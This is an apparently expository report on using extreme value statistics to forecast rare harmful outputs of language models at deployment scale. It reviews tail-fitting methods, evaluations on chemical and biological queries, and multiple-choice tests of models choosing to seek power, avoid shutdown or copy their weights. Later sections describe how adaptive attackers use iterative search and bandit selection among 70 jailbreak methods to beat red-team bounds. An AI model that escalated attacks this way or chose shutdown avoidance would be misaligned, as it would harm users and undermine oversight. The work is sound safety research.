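Analyzing every value above a threshold usually makes better use of the data than analyzing only annual maxima. Annual maxima leave out the second-highest flood of a bad year, even if it was higher than any flood in the next ten years. Test queries also don't divide naturally into periods like years, so the threshold method suits them better.

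### The shape parameter

The sign of ξ determines what kind of upper tail the distribution has.

| Shape | Upper tail | Limit for maxima | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ < 0 | stops at a finite endpoint | Weibull | uniform distribution (ξ = −1) |
| ξ = 0 | falls off roughly exponentially | Gumbel | exponential distribution |
| ξ > 0 | has no endpoint and falls off like a power | Fréchet | standard Fréchet distribution (ξ = 1) |

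Under the generalised Pareto formula, the probability of an excess of more than ten times σᵤ depends strongly on ξ. It is 0.00005 for ξ = 0 and 0.028 for ξ = 0.5. For ξ = −0.2 it is zero, because the distribution stops at u − σᵤ/ξ, which is five times σᵤ above the threshold.

Real data often don't determine the sign of ξ. Coles fits the generalised extreme value distribution to 65 years of annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia and estimates μ = 3.87 metres, σ = 0.198 and ξ = −0.05. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the sea there can never rise above 7.8 metres. But the 95% confidence interval for ξ runs from −0.21 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with all three kinds of tail.

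### Return levels

Forecasters usually report a return level, the value that draws exceed once in M on average. If a share ζ of draws lies above the threshold, the return level solves ζ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ) = 1/M, which gives

x_M = u + (σᵤ/ξ) · [(Mζ)^ξ − 1]

or u + σᵤ · log(Mζ) when ξ = 0. For annual maxima, the level that the sea exceeds in any given year with probability 1/T is

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ) · [(−log(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

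The largest value among M queries has about a 63% chance of exceeding the return level for M, so a return level is not an upper limit. Likewise, the sea has about a 63% chance of exceeding its 100-year level at least once in 100 years, and a 26% chance within 30 years.

The next table uses the fitted μ and σ for Port Pirie and varies only the shape parameter within Coles's confidence interval. Levels are in metres.

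| Shape | 10-year level | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| ξ = −0.05 (fitted) | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| ξ = 0.15 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

The 10-year levels differ by about 20 centimetres, and the 10,000-year levels differ by more than three metres. Uncertainty in ξ therefore has little effect within the range of the data but dominates a long extrapolation.

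Assuming ξ = 0, which gives the Gumbel distribution, can narrow the intervals. At Port Pirie, the Gumbel fits about as well as the general form and gives considerably more precise return levels. Coles still prefers to leave ξ free, because a good fit for ξ = 0 doesn't rule out other values, and the wider intervals describe the real uncertainty better. Even the wider intervals assume that the model is correct, so Coles regards them as a minimum.

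### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold biases the fit by including ordinary draws that the limit theorem doesn't describe, while a high one leaves few exceedances and makes the estimates noisy. With k exceedances, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. For ξ near zero, that is 0.32 with ten exceedances and 0.10 with a hundred. Getting a hundred exceedances from a test of 1,000 queries requires a threshold at the 90th percentile, which may not be far enough into the tail.

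Two plots help with the choice. If the generalised Pareto distribution holds above u, then the mean excess over any higher threshold v is

(σᵤ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

provided that ξ is below 1. A plot of the observed mean excess against v should therefore be roughly straight from u upwards. In Coles's daily rainfall data, the plot curves up to about 30 millimetres, runs fairly straight to 60 and then drops sharply. It is tempting to conclude that the tail only begins at 60, but just six days had more rain than that, and Coles starts from 30. The other plot shows the estimates of ξ and of σᵤ − ξu for a range of thresholds. Both should be constant, apart from noise, once the threshold is high enough. Neighbouring estimates share most of their data, though, so a smooth stretch of the plot is weaker evidence than it looks.

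Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 selection procedures and find none entirely satisfactory. They say the distribution usually changes gradually from its ordinary range to its tail, so there is no correct threshold. They tried many of the procedures on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen procedures based on the generalised Pareto distribution and its extensions used from 34 to 663 exceedances and gave shape estimates between 0.07 and 0.24. Their estimates of the 100-year return level still agreed fairly well, ranging from 108 to 125 millimetres.

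That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the record covers 139 summers, so estimating a 100-year level requires little extrapolation. Another 21 procedures, most of which used an estimator that assumes a heavy tail, gave levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest can't be right, because about 45 days in the record had more than 48 millimetres of rain.

Analysts often pick one threshold and treat it as known, which makes the final interval too narrow. Scarrott and MacDonald's *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification* concentrates on methods that carry the uncertainty about the threshold through to the return level. A simpler precaution is to repeat the forecast with several reasonable thresholds and report how much it changes.

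### Checking the fit

Coles recommends four plots for checking a fitted model:

- A probability plot compares fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. It is least informative for the largest values, where both probabilities are close to 1.
- A quantile plot compares fitted and observed values, so errors at the top are easier to see.
- A return level plot shows x_M against the logarithm of M, with a confidence band and the observed values. The curve is straight for ξ = 0, levels off for ξ < 0 and steepens for ξ > 0.
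- A density plot sets the fitted curve against a histogram, whose appearance depends a lot on the width of the bars.

These plots can show that a model fits the collected data poorly, but they can't check the curve beyond the largest observation. Coles therefore treats a good fit as necessary but not sufficient for extrapolation.

A model can look acceptable on diagnostic plots and still predict something impossible. Coles fits the breaking strengths of 63 glass fibres, where the extreme of interest is the weakest fibre. The fit is acceptable, but the estimated lower endpoint is −1.59 units, and strength can't be negative.

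### Probabilities need a different scale

Because q is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so its distribution has a finite endpoint and can't belong to the heavy-tailed class. Yet in a test where every q is small, the values can look heavy-tailed. Suppose that one query in 100 has a q above 0.007 and one in 1,000 has a q above 0.043, a sixfold increase. If the return level kept growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it would be 0.27 for 10,000 queries and an impossible 1.7 for 100,000.

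Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each q to a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

The inner part, −log q, falls from infinity to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1. Taking the logarithm again and changing the sign gives a score that can be any real number, with higher scores for more dangerous queries. The score is −2.6 for a q of 0.000001, 0.37 for a q of 0.5 and 4.6 for a q of 0.99. Any forecast for ψ converts back to a valid probability through q = exp(−e^(−ψ)). The score is infinite if q is exactly 0 or 1, so a query with no successes in 100 sampled responses has no usable score. This matters little if enough other queries have successes, because only the highest scores enter the fit.

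The shape of the score's tail then has a direct meaning for the worst query:

- If ξ < 0, scores stop at some finite value ψ*, and q never exceeds exp(−e^(−ψ*)). With ψ* = 0, for example, even the most dangerous query has a q of no more than 0.37.
- If ξ = 0 and the tail is exponential, the return level of the score rises in proportion to log M. This makes −log q fall as a power of M, so the worst q approaches 1.
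- If ξ > 0, the score itself grows like a power of M, and the worst q approaches 1 even faster.

When ξ = 0, the exponential tail matters because the Gumbel class also contains some distributions with a finite endpoint t*, such as one where the chance of exceeding t is proportional to exp(−1/(t* − t)) just below t*. Knowing only that the scores belong to the Gumbel class therefore doesn't settle whether the worst q approaches 1.

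### The normal distribution and the straight line

Jones and colleagues assume that the scores are in the Gumbel class and forecast with a straight line relating the logarithm of the survival function (the share of queries above a given score) to the score. They draw a rough analogy to how a language model's errors shrink during training, and argue that in this class the log survival curve becomes approximately linear at high enough scores. That approximate linearity isn't enough to justify using one line for a long forecast, as the normal distribution shows.

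For large x, the survival function S(x) of a standard normal distribution is close to φ(x)/x, where φ is its density. Its logarithm is therefore about

−x²/2 − log x − 0.92

This curve has a slope of roughly −x, so it keeps getting steeper and never settles into a straight line. To see that the normal distribution still belongs to the Gumbel class, take a high threshold u and measure the excess in units of 1/u:

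S(u + y/u) / S(u) ≈ exp(−y − y²/(2u²)) / (1 + y/u²)

If y stays fixed while u grows, both terms containing u² vanish and the ratio approaches e^(−y). This is the generalised Pareto formula with ξ = 0 and a scale of 1/u. The scale shrinks as the threshold rises, so each threshold has its own line.

In a forecast, by contrast, the data fix u and the forecaster increases y. With a threshold at the top 1% of a normal distribution, u is 2.33. Extrapolating to events a thousand times rarer requires a y of about 6.9, which makes y²/(2u²) about 4.4. Ignoring that term alone overstates the tail probability by a factor of about 80.

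Each entry in the table is the q that one query in M exceeds. The table continues the example in which one query in 100 has a q above 0.007 and one in 1,000 has a q above 0.043, and all four curves pass through both points. The log-odds column extends a straight line in log(q/(1 − q)), another common way to map probabilities onto the whole number line.

| M | Straight line in log-odds | Straight line in ψ | Normal distribution of ψ | Bounded ψ (ξ = −0.2) |
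|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | over 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Among a million queries, the forecasts for the most effective one range from nearly always working to working about one time in six. Both straight lines and the normal distribution put ψ in the Gumbel class, so the limit theorem can't be used to choose between them. The log-odds and ψ scales agree when q is close to 1 but differ greatly when q is small, as it is for all the data in this example. Even the bounded tail would be hard to rule out with a test of 1,000 queries, since the standard error of ξ is about 0.3 with ten exceedances.

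### How slowly the limit arrives

Neither theorem gives a general rate of convergence. For an exponential distribution, the excess over any threshold is exactly exponential, so the limit already holds at every threshold. Fisher and Tippett wrote that the maximum of normal draws, by contrast, approaches its limit "with extreme slowness", as quoted in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013). *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) explains Hall's 1979 result that the error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/log M, and that no choice of rescaling constants can improve on that rate. Going from a thousand draws to a million therefore only roughly halves the error.

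The Gumbel approximation converges slowly mainly because it replaces the true tail with an exponential one. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) splits the approximation for normal maxima into steps. Treating the number of draws above a high level as a Poisson count gives an error of order log(M)/M, which soon becomes negligible as M grows. Almost all the remaining error comes from the later steps, which turn the normal tail into the Gumbel form.

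Transforming the variable can speed up convergence. For the square of a normal maximum, the best possible rate is 1/(log M)², according to *Moments convergence of powered normal extremes* (2016). Squaring helps because it makes the x²/2 term in the log survival function linear, leaving only a slowly varying logarithm. A good transformation of q might also speed up convergence, but choosing one requires some knowledge of the tail that the forecaster is trying to estimate.

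For a forecast over a few orders of magnitude, an estimated shape may also work better than the theoretically correct one. Belzile and Davison fitted generalised Pareto distributions to ten million normal draws above each of the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The correct limiting shape is 0, but the fits gave −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088. Down to tail probabilities of about one in 10,000, the fitted distributions matched the true quantiles closely, and clearly better than the limiting exponential did.

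The same experiment shows the risk of taking a fitted endpoint literally. The fit above the 90th percentile implies that no draw can be more than about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, but a normal distribution has no upper limit. A slightly negative ξ for a language model's test scores is therefore weak evidence that the worst q will stay below 1.

### A tail the sample has not reached

Slow convergence leaves some trace in the data, such as a curve in the mean excess plot, but a sample can also miss the relevant tail completely. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind, perhaps in a rare language, and has a q of 0.9, while the scores of all other queries have an exponential tail. A test of 1,000 queries will include none of the unusual ones 99% of the time. Every diagnostic plot can then look perfect while the forecast for a million queries is far too low, because about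 ten of those million will be unusual.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe what happens as M grows without limit and don't give a sample size at which the limiting behaviour must have begun. A straight line over the top ten scores in a test is evidence about queries roughly as rare as those ten. Extending it to one query in a billion assumes that nothing new changes the trend over the next six orders of magnitude of rarity. Coles admits that extrapolating to unseen levels takes a leap of faith, but argues that engineers have to do it anyway and are better off with a method that has some rationale. Engineers designing a sea wall can also use knowledge of tides and storms to judge whether a forecast is physically plausible, but testers of language models have much less theory of that kind to rely on.

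Return levels also assume that the process stays the same. Coles notes that a 1,000-year sea level means little if the climate changes, and prefers to speak of levels that are unlikely to occur in a given year under current conditions. The same caution applies to a forecast of the worst q, since both the model and the queries can change within weeks of release.

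## Forecasting the most dangerous query in a large deployment

A developer who has tested m queries before release wants to know how dangerous the worst of M queries will be after release, when M may be thousands of times larger than m. Jones and colleagues' Gumbel-tail method forecasts this by fitting a straight line to the most dangerous queries in the test and extending it. The method did clearly better than a simpler forecast in most of their experiments, which extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. But more than a quarter of its forecasts of the largest q were wrong by more than a factor of ten, and it can fail badly when the test lacks a rare kind of query.

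### How the forecast works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw m queries from the same distribution as the queries that will follow release.
2. Estimate q for each one and convert it to the score ψ = −log(−log q).
3. Rank the scores. The i-th highest of m gets an estimated survival probability S of i/(m + 1), so the highest of 1,000 counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 query.
4. Fit a line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
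5. For M queries, set S to 1/M, solve the line for ψ, and convert the result back to q.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Solving for q gives

−log q = (e^b · M)^(−1/|a|)

so every tenfold increase in M multiplies −log q by the same factor, which is below 1.

As a two-point example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have q of at least 0.000001 and the top 0.1% have q of at least 0.0001. Between these thresholds, −log q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 6.1, so the forecast q for the worst of 10,000 queries is about 0.2%. Another multiplication gives 4.1, or a forecast q of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

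Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the largest q among the M queries. The forecast is the q that one query in M exceeds.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with q above some threshold. The forecaster reads the line in the other direction, from q to S. In the example, one query in about 2.4 billion has a q above one half.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when each of the M queries gets a single response, 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_M). To forecast it, they simulate a deployment, taking q from the test data for ordinary queries and from the line for queries rarer than one in m.

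The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst query fails most of the time. For independent queries, the aggregate risk equals 1 − (1 − mean q)^M, and the law in the example has a mean q of about 1.3 in a million.

| M | Forecast q of the worst query | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |
| 1 billion | 45% | practically 100% |

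Half of the mean q in this example comes from queries rarer than about one in 20,000. A test of 1,000 queries would usually include none of them, so its average q would be far too low.

### Tests on chemical and biological topics

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics, ten chemical and nine biological. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer. They measured q on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, then divided the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

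Most of the results use proxies for q instead of sampled answers. The table lists what each test counted as a failure. Errors are average absolute differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual values, so an error of 1 corresponds to being off by a factor of ten.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Gumbel-tail error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, 19 topics | one fixed harmful sentence, word for word | 1.7 | 2.4 |
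| Behaviour frequency, 19 topics | the key word, given the start of that sentence | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, 19 topics | the fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst query, sampled answers | the key word anywhere in an answer | 0.17 | no fit possible |
| Worst query, misaligned actions | the misaligned option in a two-way choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | the same | 1.05 | 4.10 |

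The baseline fits a normal distribution to all m scores, which is the same as a log-normal distribution for −log q. (Biroli's log-normal law is a different model, in which log p itself is normal.)

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Although 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average if the average error covers the same forecasts. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when the probabilities are tiny.

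The Gumbel-tail method's advantage over the baseline grew with the size of the test. Averaged over the deployment sizes, its error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's error barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.3. With the smallest test (100 queries) and the smallest deployment (10,000 queries), the two methods were equally accurate.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, and the Gumbel-tail method also made fewer of them. It underestimated the worst q in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, but that benchmark may be too low. A forecast that got the return level for M exactly right would underestimate the worst q about 63% of the time, so the method's tendency to forecast too high is stronger than comparing 34% with 50% suggests.

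The comparison doesn't show that the tail is a straight line, because the baseline differs from the Gumbel-tail method in two ways. It assumes a curved tail, and it fits all the scores instead of only the top ten. A normal distribution fitted only to the top ten might have done much better.

For behaviour frequency, the researchers used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and made forecasts only when the true share of queries above the threshold was below 1/m, so a typical test would contain none. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 or more. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets on a logarithmic scale roughly halved the Gumbel-tail error, which suggests that much of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error this way, and one with several would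 probably do better to pool them into a larger test.

The aggregate-risk test went up to M = 500,000, but the larger deployments reused queries from the same pool of 100,000, so they could not contain any query rarer than those in the pool. The researchers note that this slightly understates the risk.

### Sampling real answers

A fixed sentence is only a rough proxy for a useful answer, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where successes were very rare, and counted an answer as a success if it contained the topic's key word. They kept only the topics where no query in a first sample of 100 had q above one half, since a developer would already know about the others.

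With deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries, the average log error for the worst query was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. The paper gives the average absolute error as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix. These errors are not comparable with the 1.7 from the main test, because these forecasts covered a shorter range and because even a forecast of 1 has a log error of only 0.3 when the true q is one half. A fairer comparison is with using the largest q in the test as the forecast, which had a log error of 0.47, clearly worse than the straight line.

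When the worst q was below one half in the test but above it in deployment, the method forecast a value above one half 75% of the time. The researchers do not report how often it raised a false alarm when the worst q stayed low, which a developer would also want to know.

Sampled estimates, unlike exact probabilities, can be too high by chance, and the ten highest in a test are especially likely to be. If every one of 1,000 queries had a q of exactly 0.01, about 18 would still show four or more successes in 100 answers. The ten highest estimates would then all be at least 0.04, and a line fitted to them would forecast dangerous queries that do not exist. The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku could hardly reveal this error, because it measured the deployment queries with the same noise. A tester can reduce the error by drawing new answers to the highest-scoring queries and using only the new answers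 in the fit.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but the fit needs precise values only for the top ten queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries that are clearly outside the top ten. Angell and colleagues, and Parulekar and Liu, each suggest using their own more efficient estimates of q in the forecast.

### Misaligned actions

The method also applies when nobody is trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions developers use to set up a model for a particular use, such as a legal or medical assistant. They combined these with 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Here q is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the misaligned option, and the "worst query" is the system prompt with the highest q.

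The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Many of these cases were easy, because some system prompt in the test already pushed q above one half. In the remaining cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, so the advantage was much smaller. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods were about equally good.

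These values of q are exact probabilities of the behaviour, which avoids the problem of fixed sentences. But as the researchers acknowledge, a model's answers to short multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

They also tried using the forecasts to decide whether a red-team exercise should spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' true results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They again tended to be too high, and more so over longer ranges.

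### Why ten scores give a noisy forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into noise from ranking a small sample, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of query that the test missed.

The ranking noise occurs even if the tail is perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 query, but it could easily be a one-in-5,000 query that happened to turn up. On average, the top scores are rarer than their assigned positions, so the line climbs too fast. Regressing log S on the scores, instead of the scores on log S, makes it climb faster still. (Jones and colleagues don't state their formula for the positions, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that i/(m + 1) matches one of their plots.)

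With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the value expected for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. In the worked example, the true q for a one-in-100,000 query is 1.7%, but the forecast from 1,000 test queries, averaged on the ψ scale, would be about 5.9%. This bias grows with the ratio of M to m, which fits the pattern in the red-team exercise. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for a straight tail, but random error remains. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, they show that no reasonable method using the same ten scores could cut the mean squared error by much more than half.

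Curvature can outweigh an upward error in the average forecast or add to it, so that error isn't a reliable safety margin. On one set of users' prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a small model's response begins with an offensive word. For deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with tests of 1,000 prompts and too high with tests of 25,000. A developer who sees only the test can't tell whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

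The theoretical case for a straight line is also weak. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more queries to training, treating it as a kind of optimisation. Unlike training, however, drawing more queries does not change the model. It only takes more samples from a fixed distribution, so how fast the worst q grows depends on the shape of that distribution, not on how training behaves.

The method extrapolates along a straight line, which always takes the worst q towards 1 as the deployment grows. It can therefore forecast that a safer model's worst q will approach 1 later, but never that it will stay below a ceiling such as 0.3. If a model has such a ceiling, the forecast will eventually be too high.

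### A later test on users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 open-weight models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They again took q as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. They did not repeat the tests on dangerous topics because that would have meant releasing hazardous material.

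With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at one or more of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the largest q was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This is a serious warning about small tests, but it is weaker evidence against the method as its inventors, Jones and colleagues, used it. They used at least 100 queries and got their best results with 1,000. Here, the ten highest of 44 scores make up nearly a quarter of the test, so the line describes ordinary toxic prompts as much as extreme ones. The factors also come from the worst deployment size for each model.

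The assumption that the test and the deployment share one distribution matters at least as much as the shape of the tail. In another experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from prompts meant to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The typical forecast error was 1.8 orders of magnitude, and it rose to 3.7 when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type and the deployment prompts from the other types.

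A developer can also fine-tune the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that the line from a small test fits a larger set of queries. This reduced the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. The training needs scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so it is most useful to a developer who will make many similar forecasts.

Another option is to measure the tail under a known distribution instead of extrapolating. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), with a form of multilevel splitting that needs only the model's responses. They estimated how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output, using as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts are strings of tokens produced by a mathematical formula, and they say the results are not estimates of how often users would see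 the behaviour. The method also needs a graded score, such as response length, and such a score is harder to define for harmful answers.

### Harmless rewording

A forecast based on one query per request would miss the large variation caused by wording. When Angell and colleagues compared 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, q often varied by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated q from 0.00000013 to 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.0002 to 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B. For another, the most dangerous wording was different for each of the three models they list, so a list of risky phrasings for one model may not apply to another.

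Some of this increase comes from picking the worst of 25 rewordings, which would usually have a higher q than the original even if the original were a typical wording. A few rewordings also soften the request. For example, one removes any mention of a trick from a request for help in tricking a shop into a refund. Still, selection among near-identical values of q can't easily explain shifts this large, and plain sampling confirmed the overall pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of 100 answers was harmful for 17% of the original queries and 64% of the most dangerous rewordings.

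Testers who collect only one wording of each request learn little about how dangerous each request can become. But if they collect many wordings of a few requests, the ten highest scores may all come from one or two requests. The line would then describe how rewording changes those requests' scores, and the ten scores would contain less independent information than they seem to.

### New wordings or new requests

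Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast risk on queries outside the test. They pooled all 7,725 rewordings, put a random 30% in a test set and the other 70% in a deployment set, and forecast the chance that at least one of M new queries has a q above a threshold τ. Their formula is 1 − F(τ)^M, where they estimate F(τ) as the share of test queries with q at or below τ. They report that the forecasts matched the deployment set well at different thresholds.

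This forecast uses no fitted line and assumes nothing about the tail, so it can't go far beyond the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries has a q above τ, the forecast is zero however large M is. If exactly one does, the forecast for another 2,300 queries is 63%, but the exact 95% interval for the share of such queries is compatible with forecasts from 2.5% to 99.6%. The result shows that the estimates of q are good enough to describe a distribution within the range of the data, which is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted.

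The random split makes it easier still. Angell and colleagues do not describe grouping the rewordings by request. With 30% of the rewordings in the test set, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request fall in the deployment set is only about 0.01%, so there is roughly a 96% chance that all 309 requests appear in the test set, usually in seven or eight versions each. The experiment therefore tests new wordings of familiar requests and provides almost no evidence about new requests.

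A stricter test would keep all the rewordings of a request on the same side of the split, with about 93 requests in the test set and 216 in the deployment set. The forecasts would probably look less accurate, because 93 requests are a much smaller sample than 2,300 queries. The same limitation applies to the tests by Jones and colleagues, who made a separate forecast for each topic. The test and deployment queries on a topic came from the same model following the same instructions. Neither paper reports a forecast for a topic or request that was missing from the test set.

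## Attackers who search, learn and change method

All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but a determined attacker has good reason to send different ones. Test results can still bound such an attacker's success rate if none of the attacker's queries is much more likely than it was in the test. This bound works fairly well for an attacker who picks among methods the testers also tried, but it fails for one who improves queries step by step. Experiments on published defences show that attackers who do this can reach high success rates.

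### How much a change of distribution can raise the risk

Write D(x) for the probability that the test's attack distribution produces query x, and A(x) for the probability that the attacker sends it. Suppose that no query is more than R times as likely from the attacker as in the test, so that A(x) ≤ R · D(x) for every x. The response depends only on the query, not on who sent it, so x has the same q in both cases. One attempt by the attacker then succeeds with probability

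Σ A(x) · q(x) ≤ R · Σ D(x) · q(x) = R · p

The risk per attempt therefore rises at most R-fold.

If 3,000 attempts drawn from D all fail, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.1%. For an attacker with R = 10, the bound is 1%, and for R = 100 it is 10%. Once R reaches 1,000, the bound is 100%, so the 3,000 failures put no limit on this attacker's success rate.

R can easily reach 1,000. Suppose the test varies its queries by making ten independent choices between two equally likely options, such as a formal or a casual tone. An attacker who always uses the same combination has an R of 2^10, or 1,024.

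No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. If one query in 1,000 from D always works and the rest never do, p is 0.1%. An attacker who sends only the queries that work has an R of 1,000 and succeeds every time.

The argument also covers attackers who react to earlier results. If the limit R holds for each new query, given everything that happened before, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most N · R · p, by the union bound. If the limit doesn't hold for a share δ of the attacker's queries, the bound for one attempt becomes R · p + δ. An attacker who invents something new one time in 20 therefore raises the bound for one attempt by five percentage points.

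Testers rarely know R. They can compute the ratio for a given query if they know the token probabilities of the models that wrote the test and attack queries, but they can't compute its maximum over all possible texts. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which attackers a test can cover than for certifying a particular model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise treats a harm rate as a property of the whole test setup rather than of the model alone.

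### One round of selection and many

An attacker might draw N queries from the test distribution and send only the most promising one. The attacker can send x only if x is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N · D(x). R is therefore at most N, however well the attacker chooses.

That limit no longer applies when the attacker works in rounds, generating k variants of the current query each time and keeping the best. Compared with keeping a variant at random, one round makes any particular outcome at most k times as likely. These factors multiply over T rounds, so the limit becomes k^T, although the attacker has looked at only k · T queries. For example, six rounds of ten variants use 60 queries and can make an outcome up to a million times as likely. Multilevel splitting reaches one-in-a-million events with small samples in the same way.

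Real searches run much longer. Nasr and colleagues mention a common gradient-based attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune 20 tokens. If a test chose those 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, each possible sequence would have a probability of about 10^−90.

The table shows what 3,000 clean attempts imply for different attackers.

| What the attacker does | Largest R | 95% bound on success per attempt |
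|---|---|---|
| draws from the test distribution | 1 | 0.1% |
| sends the most promising of 10 draws | 10 | 1% |
| always uses one of 70 methods that were equally common in the test | 70 | 7% |
| fixes ten two-way choices that the test made at random | 1,024 | none |
| settles on one 20-token text that the test would draw at random | about 10^90 | none |

A search gets near its maximum factor only if the feedback shows which variants are closer to succeeding. If every variant draws the same refusal and the attacker learns nothing else, the attacker can only choose among them at random, and the search does no better than plain sampling. An attacker who can read the model's token probabilities almost always has a graded signal to follow, while one who sees only the responses has to rely on differences between refusals.

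### Learning which known methods work

Some attackers use only published methods and learn which ones work on their target. A bandit algorithm automates this. It repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, observes only the reward of the option it chose, and gradually chooses the options with the highest rewards more often.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, gave such algorithms 70 known jailbreak methods and 15 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. The algorithms first learned on about 9,000 requests, trying one method on each, then applied what they had learned to 1,239 new requests. The reported gains over choosing a method uniformly at random were 37% for one algorithm and 27% for another, which appear to be percentage points.

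The best method depended heavily on the model. One method succeeded on an average of 73% of requests across models, but on only about 6% for a 20-billion-parameter model, where a bandit algorithm succeeded on 49%. Testing only the method with the best overall record could therefore badly underestimate the risk for a particular model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept only the ten weakest of the 70 methods. Several learning algorithms still succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for uniform choice. Much of this gain probably came from avoiding methods that backfire, because the same requests succeeded about 44% of the time with no jailbreak, and the ten weakest methods lowered that rate on average. The main comparison, which used all 70 methods, is better evidence that learning makes an attacker more dangerous.

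Learning also takes thousands of attempts with feedback. The bandit algorithms succeeded much less often when the researchers skipped the separate learning phase. But an attacker can learn on one model and attack another. Using preferences learned on a 12-billion-parameter model gave an 87% success rate against a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, two percentage points lower than when the preferences were learned on the target itself. In a preliminary trial on Grok, a closed model, using preferences learned on a small open model gave a success rate of only 21%.

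### Search combined with repeated sampling

Many evaluations of search attacks use a lot of compute to optimise a query, then check a single greedy response. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that this wastes most of the attack's potential.

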